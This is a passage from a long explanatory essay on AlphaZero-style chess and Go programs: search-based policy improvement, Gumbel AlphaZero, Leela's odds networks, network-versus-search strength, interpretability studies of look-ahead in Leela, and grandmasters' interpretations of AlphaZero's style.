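The solution's expected score, calculated from the search's own averages, is never lower than that of the priors. Leaving the priors unchanged is always an option, and it carries no penalty because its divergence is zero. Any other distribution can be the solution only if it raises the expected score by at least as much as its penalty.

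Grill and colleagues prove that each simulation goes to the move where one more visit would raise this objective fastest. The visit counts therefore keep moving towards the exact solution. If that solution stayed fixed, then after N simulations with M legal moves, no move's share of the visits (counting one extra visit for each move) would differ from it by more than (M − 1)/(M + N). With 35 legal moves, that limit is about 4 percentage points after 800 simulations and 40 after 50.

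The proof takes the averages as given, so if the network misjudges the positions the search reaches, the search can make the policy worse. The results of finished games eventually correct such errors, but only if the games reach positions that expose them.

### When the search is too small

Visit counts are a poor target when there are few simulations. If the search finds a good move late, too few simulations remain to visit it often, and a move with no visits cannot gain probability at all. Grill and colleagues tested the exact solution in place of visit counts, using a scaled-down version of MuZero (a successor of AlphaZero) on video games and simulated robots. On Ms. Pac-Man, the exact solution did much better than visit counts with 5 simulations per move, but only slightly better with 50.

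*Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which searching makes play worse. Three moves have true scores of 0, 0 and 1, and priors of 50%, 30% and 20%. Choosing at random according to the priors scores 0.2 on average. A program that tries only the two moves with the highest priors and plays the better one always scores 0.

Their solution, Gumbel AlphaZero, adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each prior. Picking the move with the highest total is then equivalent to drawing a move at random with the probabilities given by the priors. The program evaluates the few moves with the highest totals, adds a bonus to each that rises with its score, and plays the one that now has the highest total. Without the bonus, it would choose each move with exactly its prior probability. The bonus can only make it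 switch to a move with an equal or better score, so if the scores are correct, it does at least as well on average as it would by drawing from the priors. In the example above, two simulations include the winning move 49% of the time, so a large enough bonus raises the average score from 0.2 to 0.49.

For larger searches, Gumbel AlphaZero splits its simulations into rounds and drops half of the remaining moves after each round. It also trains the priors on the moves' scores instead of their visit counts, and treats moves it hasn't visited as average. In 9×9 Go, ordinary MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while Gumbel MuZero learned with two.

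This flaw probably did little harm to the original AlphaZero, which ran 800 simulations in positions with perhaps 35 legal moves. When Danihelka and colleagues trained both versions on chess with 400 simulations, the new version matched the old one. But the original method does depend on its noise, because without it a search of 800 simulations would often fail to try a move with a prior of 1%. The move's target would then be zero, and the network would learn to give the move an even lower prior.

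### MuZero and more recent work

AlphaZero needs the rules of the game to work out which position follows a move. MuZero, which DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2020, learns to predict the result of a move instead. According to *NPFL139, Lecture 12*, from the same Prague course as the lecture on UCT, MuZero has one function that turns its observations into an internal state, another that predicts the next internal state after a move, and a third that gives a policy and a value. The internal state only has to support accurate predictions of rewards, values and policies, so it doesn't have to correspond to a chess position. MuZero therefore also works on video games, where it isn't given the rules, but Danihelka and colleagues note that AlphaZero learns chess faster.

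*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* studied what MuZero's search contributes in Go, video games and other tasks. The search was most useful during learning, for computing the training targets and generating the data.

Tree search may not be the best way to learn values. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026) trained a network without it on Connect Four and 7×7 Hex, where perfect solvers supply the true values. The training target for each position was the best value, for the player to move, among the positions one move away. The network learned substantially more accurate values than their version of AlphaZero. One likely reason is that the result of a self-play game reflects every later mistake and random move, which the one-move target leaves out. They also found that search still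 helps turn accurate values into strong moves. Both games are far smaller than chess, so these findings may not carry over.

Other researchers have kept the search and changed how AlphaZero uses it. In *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026) reduce a move's apparent advantage when the estimate behind it is uncertain. They report better overall results in experiments that included Gumbel AlphaZero on chess and 9×9 Go. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) is part of the research on where self-play games should begin. AlphaZero starts every game from the initial position, which takes a lot of computation when games are long. The Go program KataGo starts some of its games from altered versions of positions in earlier games, which speeds up early training.

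Joshi's method, search-contempt, changes the search so that self-play produces more difficult positions. The program explores the opponent's replies normally until a position has had a set number of visits, then keeps choosing replies in the same proportions, even if one turns out to be much better. It therefore plays as if its opponent looked only briefly at each position. With 1,000 simulations per move, ordinary self-play gave mostly draws. With the limit set to 5 visits, wins and losses together were about as common as draws, and Joshi describes games full of trapped pieces and long-term sacrifices. He projects that such games could cut the cost of training to tens of thousands of dollars. His comparison shows that changing the search can greatly change the style of the games a network learns from.

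### What the value means

AlphaZero's value for a position estimates the average result if play continued as in its training games. In those games, both sides use recent versions of the same network, search briefly and play some moves at random.

The value the network assigns to a position reflects how often AlphaZero goes wrong in self-play, so it can differ from the result of perfect play. With perfect play, every chess position is a win, a draw or a loss, so the only possible values would be +1, 0 and −1. If a position is theoretically drawn but one side usually makes mistakes in self-play, the other side gets a positive value, such as 0.3.

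The value does not measure how hard a position is for a person, either. Suppose that for ten moves in a row, Black has only one move that holds the draw. If AlphaZero finds all ten, the value is about 0, though most human players would lose. A trivial position with only the kings left might also have a value of 0.

The loss function doesn't reward beauty, material, activity or a quick win. A checkmate on move 25 and one on move 90 both count as +1. A guaranteed draw is worth as much as an even chance of winning or losing, so training neither encourages nor discourages risk for its own sake. If AlphaZero gives higher values to positions with a particular feature, the simplest explanation is that similar positions had better results in self-play. The feature may have caused those results or may just tend to occur in good positions.

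### Networks trained to beat weaker players

Some of Leela's networks learned from games against weaker opponents. They are built for odds games, in which the stronger player starts without a piece. An ordinary network's evaluations assume an equally strong opponent, so it should rate the starting position without a queen as almost certainly lost. The queen-odds network rates the same position as completely equal, according to its developer, notune, in *LeelaQueenOdds*. Both evaluations may be right, because they predict results against opponents of different strengths.

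The queen-odds network learned from games against Maia 1900, a network that imitates human players. In *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the programs on his home computers, says that the team starts from an existing strong network and trains it further on 100,000 to 500,000 games. In the same forum thread, Kolby Mcgowan, who generated many of the games, explains that the two sides never switch colours, so the network learns to play odds chess with one colour and to predict human moves with the other. According to notune, it plays Black at a reasonable strength only with a setting that swaps the colours.

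This training works well against people. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports an unofficial 18-game match in which a specialised network, playing without one knight, won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2 against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. In 2026 a Leela program played a series of blitz games in which it gave up its queen for a knight. Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's strongest grandmasters, was the only player with a winning score at the slower time limit, 20 to 14.

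The odds networks also prefer different moves. Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* shows Leela retreating a knight to avoid an exchange, although this worsens its position and an equally strong opponent would probably punish it. It also shows Leela choosing strange pawn structures that few people have experience with. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) adds that in the queen-for-knight games the program often aimed for closed positions, where people found it hard to make progress without giving back material. These are selected examples and general impressions, but such preferences make sense for a program that depends on its opponent making mistakes.

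Joshi's measurements are more precise. He had Leela play without its queen against a fixed opponent, with different amounts of search:

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, more searching eventually made the results worse. A deeper search finds the opponent's best replies, so it avoids traps that would fool only a weaker player. Search-contempt continues to model the opponent as imperfect, and its results kept improving with more searching.

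The training opponents are very likely a major reason the odds programs' preferences differ from AlphaZero's. A move that loses to AlphaZero's best reply gets a low value in AlphaZero's self-play, but it can get a high value in training against a network that usually misses the reply. Comparing the programs doesn't isolate the effect of the opponents, though, because the odds programs also have special opening books and search settings and start with fewer pieces.

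## How much of its judgement is in the network, and how much in the search?

AlphaZero's 30th move in "Exactly how to attack" shows how a preference can come from more than one part of the program. The policy prior favoured retreating the attacked bishop. The search ranked the pawn push 30.d5 first, but only because the network gave high values to the positions that follow. An explanation of such a move has to consider the prior, the values and the search separately.

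### Playing without search

The simplest test is to switch the search off. Silver and colleagues did this for Go in their 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero, using the large version that trained for 40 days. The raw network just played the move with the highest prior. The other programs had five seconds a move:

| Program | Elo rating |
| --- | --- |
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
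| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol) | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan (beat Fan Hui) | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's raw network | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Master used almost the same method as AlphaGo Zero but also learned from human games. It had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

Removing the search lowers AlphaGo Zero's rating by 2,130 Elo points. Taken literally, that gap means the raw network would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. Nobody could measure so low a rate directly, so the figure must rest on results against programs of intermediate strength. The raw network was still only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, which used search and ran on 176 graphics processors. At that gap, the raw network would be expected to score about 37% against AlphaGo Fan.

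The same paper also describes the reverse experiment, in which the search stayed the same and the network changed. The team trained four networks on one fixed set of self-play games. Replacing AlphaGo Lee's type of network with a residual network added more than 600 points, and merging the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more, partly because a merged network runs faster. So the full program depends heavily on both parts, and it makes no sense to credit the network with, for instance, 60% of its strength, because the search helps more when the values it collects are better.

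For chess, the best figures come from another DeepMind team. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) tested AlphaZero playing in three ways. When it played the move with the highest prior, which takes one pass through the network, its rating was 1777. When it had the network evaluate the position after each legal move and chose the move with the best value, its rating was 1992. When it ran a normal search of 400 simulations, its rating was 2470.

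The prior alone rates 693 Elo points below the small search, so it would score about 2% against it. On tactical puzzles, the prior alone solved 56%, the value alone 82%, and the search 96%. The value-only method already does some search, because it looks one move ahead. At match speed, AlphaZero runs 400 simulations in less than a hundredth of a second, so the gap between the raw network and the program that played Stockfish must be much larger than 693 points. The gap looks smaller than in Go partly because, as Silver and colleagues note, frequent draws compress the Elo scale in chess.

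### Playing with less time

Some people take the games at unequal time as evidence that AlphaZero hardly needs its search. With a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, AlphaZero won while examining about one ten-thousandth as many positions. In shogi, Silver and colleagues gave it a hundredth of Elmo's time, and it still won 46% of the games while examining about one forty-thousandth as many positions.

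These results show that AlphaZero got far more out of each position it searched than its opponents did. They don't test the network alone, because even the shortest of these searches was large. In a 60-move game, the full time limit averages a little over three minutes a move. A hundredth of that is about two seconds, enough for AlphaZero to search more than 100,000 positions.

### Trading training for search

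A developer with a fixed amount of computing power can use it to train a better network or to search longer during a game. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this trade-off by training many AlphaZero-style programs on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. A program with less training could match one with more if it searched longer, and the amount of extra search needed followed a simple rule. Jones had expected search to be a poor substitute for training. His explanation is that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve the network's play in every position it might encounter.

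Strength also rose smoothly with computing power. A program with twice its opponent's computing power won about two thirds of the games, a lead of 120 Elo points. If this pattern holds for every further doubling, the odds of winning equal the ratio of computing power, so a tenfold advantage gives odds of ten to one. A later paper, *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, adds that the relation between Elo and the logarithm of training compute was the same on every board size Jones tried. Jones warned that such regularity might be specific to Hex and its simple rules.

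Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found similar laws for Connect Four and Pentago, and applied them to AlphaZero. If the laws carry over to chess, shogi and Go, DeepMind could have used networks up to a hundred times larger and got a stronger player from the same training time. They point out that AlphaZero's rating barely rose late in training, as one would expect if the network were too small. This is a long extrapolation, from two small games to three very large ones. A smaller network also runs faster, which allows a bigger search in timed games, and the training laws don't account for this advantage.

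DeepMind's choices in 2017 partly determined how much of AlphaZero's judgement is in its network. The chess network had 27.6 million parameters. A larger one, without searching, would probably have chosen more of the moves that AlphaZero chose with search.

### Grandmaster chess without search

Ruoss and colleagues tested how well a network can play without search. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 score every legal move in every position, with 50 milliseconds per move, which gave them 15.3 billion scored moves. They then trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, to predict the scores. Unlike AlphaZero's residual network, a transformer can pass information between any two parts of its input in a single step. The program plays whichever legal move the network scores highest.

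The largest version, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2895 against people in blitz games on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It can't have done this from memory, since almost every game soon reaches a position that was not in the training data. Against other programs on the same site, its rating was only 2299. Ratings from different groups of opponents are hard to compare, but part of the gap may be because engines punish every tactical oversight, while people with a few seconds on the clock often miss them. Stockfish, given the same 50 milliseconds per move it had used to produce the training scores, was about 400 points stronger than the network.

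The strongest recent results come from Leela. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes the transformer Leela now uses. It keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares and learns which squares are closely linked by the way pieces move. Opposite corners are far apart on the board, for example, but a bishop can travel between them in one move. These links can change with the position. The paper's network, Leela-CF, has 191 million parameters and learned from games in which an earlier Leela searched 600 positions per move.

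Monroe and colleagues set their rating scale by giving Ruoss's largest network the same 2299, so the figures from the two papers can go side by side, although small differences mean little:

| Program | Highest prior | Best value one move ahead | 400 simulations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela's network in Ruoss and colleagues | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| Ruoss's largest transformer | – | 2299 | – |
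| Leela-CF (2026) | 2374 | 2466 | – |

With a single pass through its network, Leela-CF is rated above Ruoss's transformer, which needs about 56 times as much calculation per move. When Leela-CF looks one move ahead, it is level with AlphaZero searching 400 positions, so some of the judgement that AlphaZero needed a search for is now in a network.

Some kinds of judgement may suit a network better than a search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) gives the example of a fortress, a position in which the weaker side can't be beaten because the attacker can't break through. Fortresses are hard to recognise by search, since the stronger side can shuffle its pieces for dozens of moves without changing anything. The paper's network picked the only drawing move and correctly evaluated the position as a draw.

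Ruoss's transformer and Leela-CF are "searchless" only in how they play. Ruoss's transformer learned from scores produced by Stockfish's search, and Leela-CF learned from target moves produced by Leela's search. AlphaZero's own network also learned its priors by imitating earlier searches. A preference that began in the search, such as one for a certain kind of sacrifice, can therefore show up in the raw network.

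### Looking ahead inside the network

A network that learns to predict the outcome of a search might do it by recognising patterns or by working out some of the moves itself. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for signs that a Leela transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters works out moves ahead. They used only its policy prior, without search.

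"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" starts with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and keeps the 22,500 that a Leela network solved and a weaker Leela network did not. In one of them, White's only winning move is knight to g6. Black has to take the knight with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the stronger network looks ahead to the checkmate, it should hold some information about the rook's move while choosing the knight's.

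Their first experiment used a method called activation patching. They altered a copy of each puzzle, for example by adding or removing one piece, so that the strong network's choice of best move changed but the weak network's output hardly did. They ran the strong network on both versions. Then they copied its internal numbers (activations) for one square at one layer from the altered run into the original run, and let the calculation continue. If the correct move became much less likely, that square's activations must have held information the network needed to find it.

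In the early layers, the square that mattered was the one where the two positions differed. In the last layers it was g6, where the knight was about to go. In between, it was h4, the square of White's move after that. Over the whole set of puzzles, tampering with that future square at layer 10 would typically reduce a 50% probability for the correct move to 13%. Tampering with the most influential of the other 61 squares would reduce it only to about 37%.

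The second experiment examined how this information travels. Each layer has 24 attention heads, and each head calculates a weight for every pair of squares, which sets how much information flows from one to the other. One head, the twelfth in layer 12, often linked the square of the future move to the square of the immediate one. Jenner and colleagues set the weight for that link, one of about 1.5 million in the network, to zero. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this was enough to reduce a 50% probability to 18% or less. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had much less effect.

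They also found 78 heads that follow the moves of one type of piece: 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. When the future move was a rook move, they blocked the rook heads from carrying information away from the square where the rook would land. The network could still represent the move but was less able to use its consequences. In 60% of the puzzles, the correct first move lost as much probability as in the previous experiment. Blocking the heads for other pieces made little difference.

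Finally, they trained a probe, a small model used to extract information from the network's activations, to predict White's move after next. It was right 92% of the time. The same probe on a network with random parameters was right 15% of the time, so the probe cannot have solved the puzzles by itself.

The first two experiments are the stronger evidence. A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, but interfering with a future move's square changed the move the network chose. But the puzzles are a very selective sample. In 83% of them, the opponent replies on the square the player has just moved to, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, and the effects were weaker in the rest. The experiments also followed only one line of play, so they don't show whether the network compares alternatives, as a search does.

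Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, took up both points with the same network. He found traces of the player's third and fourth moves, though his probes could read the fourth only poorly. In 609 puzzles with two promising lines, he disturbed the squares that belonged to one line, and the network often switched to the other, which suggests that it considers alternatives. But the mechanism varied a great deal with the type of position, so the network seems to use several specialised procedures for calculating moves rather than one general one. The head that Jenner and colleagues singled out mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, but no single head stood out in puzzles where the first three moves all went to different squares.

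Lin, Jin and colleagues studied a newer Leela network, BT4, in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026). They replaced the network's layers with approximations built from features that people can interpret, such as "squares this bishop can reach", and traced which features raised the probability of each move. The calculations for different candidate moves ran largely in parallel, whereas each simulation in AlphaZero's search depends on the results of earlier ones.

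All of this evidence is about Leela's transformers. AlphaZero's network is smaller, of a different type and much weaker without search, so it may look ahead less, or not at all. But the experiments do show that a neural network can do some calculation without a search, as well as supply intuition.

### Solutions the network finds and then drops

The network can also find a winning move and not choose it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, took the activations from each layer of the Leela network that Jenner had studied and fed them straight into the part that produces the priors, skipping the remaining layers. This gave them a full set of move probabilities for each layer. The moves got better in later layers, and their rating rose from about 600 after the first layer to 1,117 after the twelfth and 2,268 after the last.

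In many puzzles, the right move ranked first in a middle layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", repeated Jenner's experiments on them, and found the same signs of look-ahead, though somewhat weaker. About 87% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of the puzzles the network chose a quiet move instead.

They suspected that the late layers had a general preference for safety. To test this, they shifted the activations near the end of the network to make it give less weight to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 72% of the forgotten puzzles. In a separate set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles, the same change let the network solve 519 it had previously missed, but it failed on 129 it had previously solved. The experiment is good evidence that caution suppresses many of the correct moves, though it doesn't show how the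 network implements that caution.

The caution is probably useful in most games. The final layer, where much of the suppression happens, also raises the network's rating by about 600 points. Puzzles are selected for having a single winning move, but in an ordinary game a similar-looking sacrifice more often loses a piece for nothing.

In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's value was higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move with the highest prior. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that Leela uses in training, an average of 93% of the visits went to the correct move. The values thus led the search to the correct move despite a cautious prior. The same happened with 30.d5 in "Exactly how to attack", which had a low prior but high values. If this is common, AlphaZero's raw network will seem more cautious than the program does in its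 games, and a study of the priors alone would underestimate how readily the program gives up material.

Search does not remove the prior's influence entirely. Leela needed more simulations to find these moves with the final layer's priors than with the previous layer's, although the final layer's priors helped in puzzles that the network already solved. The value can have blind spots as well as the prior. Lin and colleagues describe a position in which White can checkmate at once by capturing the h7 pawn with the queen. BT4's prior gave that move 29% and a pawn capture 36%. They traced this preference to features concerned with defending White's pawn on g2, which no longer matters if the game is over. Even a tiny search would find the checkmate, because search scores a finished game by the rules.

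### Where the engines stand in 2026

Leela still has AlphaZero's design, with a large network and MCTS, but transformers have replaced the residual network. Monroe and colleagues compared a version of the engine that used a transformer with one that used an older type of network of about the same size. The transformer added more than 100 Elo points at all three time limits they tried, while Stockfish gained about 46 points in the 14 months between versions 16 and 17. Better judgement in the network thus made the full engine stronger too. Leela with these transformers beat Stockfish in the final of a Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) knockout cup and won two other TCEC tournaments.

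Stockfish has nevertheless won most of the major events. It beat Leela 57.5 to 42.5 in the 2025 TCEC final, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish dominates TCEC Superfinal, wins the title for the 18th time*. In 2026 Leela missed the final for the first time in several seasons, and Stockfish beat a newer engine, Reckless, 59 to 41, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*.

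How far Leela trails Stockfish depends on the conditions. The 2025 final implies a gap of about 50 Elo points. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites the Computer Chess Rating Lists of April 2026, which rate Stockfish at 3652 and Leela at 3444, a gap of 208. Hardware probably explains much of the difference, because Leela's large network needs a powerful graphics card and Stockfish doesn't.

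Stockfish has a small, very fast network and relies far more on its alpha-beta search than AlphaZero does. On the best hardware, Stockfish 18 can search over 500 million positions a second, about eight times as many as Stockfish 8 did against AlphaZero. Stockfish's programmers also still choose some of the network's inputs. They added information about threats in Stockfish 18 and about pairs of pawns in Stockfish 19, neither of which AlphaZero's input included. But Stockfish's network trains on positions scored by the network of Leela, a program built on AlphaZero's design, so it has absorbed some of Leela's judgement.

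## What did expert players see in its games?

DeepMind did not release AlphaZero, so most players know it only from its published games. Grandmasters who looked at them soon agreed on what stood out, including sacrifices that brought an advantage dozens of moves later and opposing pieces that could hardly move. It is harder to say which preferences lead the program to play this way.

### How Sadler and Regan worked

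*Game Changer*, by Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan, is the fullest attempt to interpret AlphaZero's games. Sadler is a grandmaster who has won the British Championship twice, and Regan is a Women's International Master with a mathematics degree. They were following a tournament in London in December 2017 when they heard about the first ten games. Both had known Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, when he was a strong junior player, and they suggested a book to him. They recalled in a 2019 interview that DeepMind first asked them to go through new games and pick twenty good ones to accompany the *Science* paper.

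Sadler and Regan had more than two thousand unpublished games for the book. *Book review* (2019), a reader's review on Chess.com, gives the number as 2,350, all played against Stockfish in early 2018. Sadler and Regan also had AlphaZero's evaluations, and its developers ran test games and positions for them. The pair formed hypotheses about the style the program's design should produce, then looked for that style in the games against Stockfish.

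Peter Heine Nielsen headed the team of analysts working for Magnus Carlsen, then the world champion. In *When Magnus met AlphaZero* (2019), he writes that AlphaZero's developers helped the team confirm or refute its ideas. One of his examples is the Grünfeld Defence, an opening that Stockfish does not choose as Black, so DeepMind fixed the first few moves and had AlphaZero play test games from there.

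This was much better than generalising from ten famous wins. But Sadler and Regan checked their ideas mainly against games from the same matches that had suggested them, and supported their themes mostly with annotated examples. These examples show that AlphaZero sometimes played in a certain way, but not how often it could have done so but didn't.

### What they found

Mobility is the most common theme. AlphaZero finds active squares for its own pieces and takes squares away from the opponent's. The most extreme example in Sadler and Regan is a 2017 game they call "Risky rooks", in which Stockfish, playing Black, retreated its queen to the corner square h8 on move 45. AlphaZero gave up a rook for a knight and put its other rook on f6, blocking the queen's only diagonal.

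Black's queen has two legal moves in the position Sadler and Regan print after White's 50th move, though they write that it had just one. Both lose the queen, because a pawn can take it on g7 and White's queen can take it if it captures the rook on f6. AlphaZero was four pawns behind by the usual count of material, but Black was practically playing without a queen. Stockfish gave the queen up for the rook on move 56 and lost four moves later. The limit of a minute a move in that match doesn't seem to explain the retreat to h8, because Sadler's own engines chose the same move after six hours.

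In "Endgame class", AlphaZero had the black pieces and a pawn on a3, two squares from promotion. Sadler thought this pawn was one of its greatest strengths. AlphaZero let a knight take it and meanwhile pushed another pawn to g3, where it shut White's king into the corner. It then exchanged White's active pieces and left the passive ones on the board. In the final position, White's knight is on f6, normally a superb square deep in Black's half, but too far away to stop the pawn that is about to become a queen.

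Advancing the rook's pawn can restrict the enemy king. When White pushes a pawn from h2 to h6 against a king on g8, the pawn covers g7, one of the king's few ways off the back row. Sadler says that the rest of the game is then about opening lines or getting a rook to the back row, and that "giving up material doesn't really matter" because the advantage lasts. In one of the Grünfeld test games, AlphaZero advanced the pawn on moves 17, 18 and 19, after the players had exchanged queens. Attacks on the king usually need a queen, so this looks like a plan to cramp Black for a long time rather than to force a quick checkmate.

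AlphaZero's sacrifices also often take many moves to bring a benefit. In a typical human combination, a player gives up a piece and wins something back within a few moves. Nielsen describes a game in the Anti-Moscow Gambit, a sharp opening in which White gives up a pawn. AlphaZero kept improving its pieces unhurriedly, even when Black got a passed pawn (one that no enemy pawn can stop) two squares into White's half. It won its own pawn back only on move 37, about thirty moves after giving it up. According to McGourty, Sadler counts seven pawn sacrifices in "Exactly how to attack", the game with the pawn push 30.d5.

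Sadler and Regan also report that AlphaZero favours positions with opposite-coloured bishops, where each side has one bishop and the two move on different colours. Endgames with these bishops are often drawn, but with more pieces on the board they tend to help the attacker, whose bishop can attack squares the defender's bishop can't guard. Sadler knew AlphaZero's habits, and in "Endgame class" he expected it to exchange a bishop for a knight, reach opposite-coloured bishops and invade on the light squares. Instead it gave away the a3-pawn, which he writes took him "completely by surprise". The themes describe AlphaZero's play well after the event, but even the person who had studied it most closely could not always use them to predict its plan.

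The last theme is an apparent indifference to material. In DeepMind's announcement of the 2018 results, Silver and colleagues write that AlphaZero seems to value material less than people do, and gives it up early for gains that come much later. They are right to say "seems", because a sacrifice could mean either that AlphaZero values material little or that it values the compensation highly.

In one test game, DeepMind fixed the moves through Black's ninth. AlphaZero, playing Black, gave up a pawn on its first free move with 10...f4, an idea Carlsen later borrowed. Nielsen thinks AlphaZero rated its position poorly and the sacrifice as the least bad option.

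### Explanations from the program's design

Sadler and Regan attribute AlphaZero's style partly to how it searches. AlphaZero averages over many lines, while Stockfish relies on the best one. They think this averaging leads AlphaZero towards positions that are promising in general, much as a strong player may aim for a position that feels good and work out the details later.

Suppose White can choose between two moves. After the first, Black has ten replies. Nine leave White with an expected score of 0.75, and one leaves White with an even 0.50. After the second, every reply leaves White with 0.52. A minimax engine picks the second move because it scores each move by Black's best reply. An engine that takes a plain average over Black's replies picks the first move, which scores 0.725.

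As AlphaZero searches, it sends more of its simulations to Black's good reply. Once that reply has about 92% of the visits, the first move's average falls to 0.52. Averaging should therefore matter mainly deep in the tree, where positions get few visits.

The network's values probably have a similar effect however long the search is, because they reflect how often Black missed such replies in self-play.

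Either mechanism would help explain Sadler and Regan's observation that AlphaZero evaluated some positions very differently from conventional engines. Those engines rated many positions at exactly 0.00, often because they had found one line that forces a draw. *Book review* describes a chapter on positions that the three leading engines of the time, Stockfish, Komodo and Houdini, all rated equal but AlphaZero did not. In one of these games, AlphaZero slowly built up an attack on the king, exchanged that advantage for more active pieces, and won.

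Matthew Lai gave Sadler and Regan another explanation, based on the evaluation. Mobility and attacking chances are old ideas in computer chess, he said, but handcrafted engines apply them with little or no selectivity, so these features must have low weights to avoid distorting the evaluation of positions where they don't matter. A neural network is non-linear, so the effect of one feature can depend on all the others. It can therefore give mobility no weight in most positions and great weight in a few.

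Suppose, for example, that a certain advantage in mobility is worth three pawns in one position out of ten and nothing in the other nine. If a formula has to use a single weight, the best compromise is the average, 0.3 pawns. That weight slightly overvalues the advantage in nine of the positions and undervalues it by 2.7 pawns in the tenth, where the engine may reject a winning sacrifice.

Stockfish 8 could do a little better than this because it had separate weights for the middlegame and the endgame, but its score was still a sum. In a sample position in *Game Changer*, its middlegame formula gives White 147 units for mobility and Black 151, a difference of only 4. Black's slight material advantage counts for 52, and White's better king safety for 79. In "Risky rooks", a sum of this kind gives Black the full material value of a queen and then subtracts something for the queen's lack of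 moves. A non-linear evaluation could give the trapped queen very little value from the start.

Lai added that AlphaZero maximises its expected score and so is "not so tied to keeping the material balance". It was trained to do that, but a program with the same objective could still have learned that material nearly always decides the game.

Both explanations are plausible, and both could be true. Comparing AlphaZero with Stockfish cannot show which matters more, because the two programs differed in both search and evaluation. Lai claimed only that the network can "potentially" learn to apply such ideas selectively. David Silver, who led the research, told Sadler and Regan that the network might have learned features that are useful to a machine but hard for a person to interpret. What people call "mobility" could then overlap only partly with what the network learned.

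### Kasparov, Habu and Lee Sedol

In *Chess, a Drosophila of reasoning*, the editorial that accompanied the *Science* paper, Garry Kasparov (2018) was pleased to find that AlphaZero had "a dynamic, open style like my own". He wrote that it preferred positions that looked risky and aggressive to him, whereas people had expected machines to approach perfection through endless dry manoeuvring and draws. "I would say that its style reflects the truth", he wrote, arguing that AlphaZero programs itself while most programs reflect the prejudices of their programmers.

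The reviewer of *Game Changer* for the London Review of Books could not tell whether Kasparov meant this seriously. Taken literally, it claims too much. Nobody told AlphaZero to value activity, but people chose its network, the length of its searches and the amount of randomness in its training games. Joshi's experiments with search-contempt show that a different search can lead to very different self-play games. AlphaZero's results are good evidence that its preferences work, but they don't show that other preferences would work less well. If strong results were enough to show that a program's preferences reflect the truth, those of today's Stockfish, which is almost certainly stronger than AlphaZero was, would be closer to it. Kasparov himself warned that such systems will sometimes miss exceptions to their own rules.

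The comparison to Kasparov caught on. Raymond Keene, in his *Spectator* column *Game changer* (2019), takes it to be the conclusion of Sadler and Regan's whole book. When an interviewer asked Sadler and Regan which player came closest to AlphaZero, they named Kasparov first and pointed to one of his wins that used exactly the same strategy as one of AlphaZero's, but they also named four others. Judit Polgar, the strongest female player in history, built up her attacks in a similar way, and the former world champion Viswanathan Anand had played a knight manoeuvre that reminded them of AlphaZero. Mikhail Botvinnik, world champion for most of the years from 1948 to 1963, liked to close the centre and play on the flanks. Carlsen is similarly flexible about material. These players' styles have little in common, so each comparison probably captures one side of AlphaZero's play.

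In shogi, the position of AlphaZero's king surprised people most. Yoshiharu Habu, the first player to hold seven major shogi titles at once, told DeepMind that moving the king to the centre goes against shogi theory and seems to put it in danger, but that AlphaZero "remains in control". An exposed king is especially risky in shogi because players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own, so an attack can come from almost anywhere. The theory may still hold for people, because a king in the centre may be safe only for a player who calculates as reliably as AlphaZero.

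The best-known reaction of this kind was to AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, which Dean (2026) recalls in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*. Almost all the commentators agreed that no human would play it. DeepMind's engineers put the probability that a human would at 1 in 10,000, presumably using the network that had learned to predict human moves. Lee thought for more than 12 minutes before replying, and lost the game. He later said that he had thought AlphaGo was based on probability calculation, but that this move changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

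The 1 in 10,000 figure measures how unlikely a human was to play the move. Neither that figure nor Lee's word "creative" shows why AlphaGo chose the move. Dean approvingly quotes one of the engineers, who called AlphaGo "really a very, very simple program".

### Are the ideas new?

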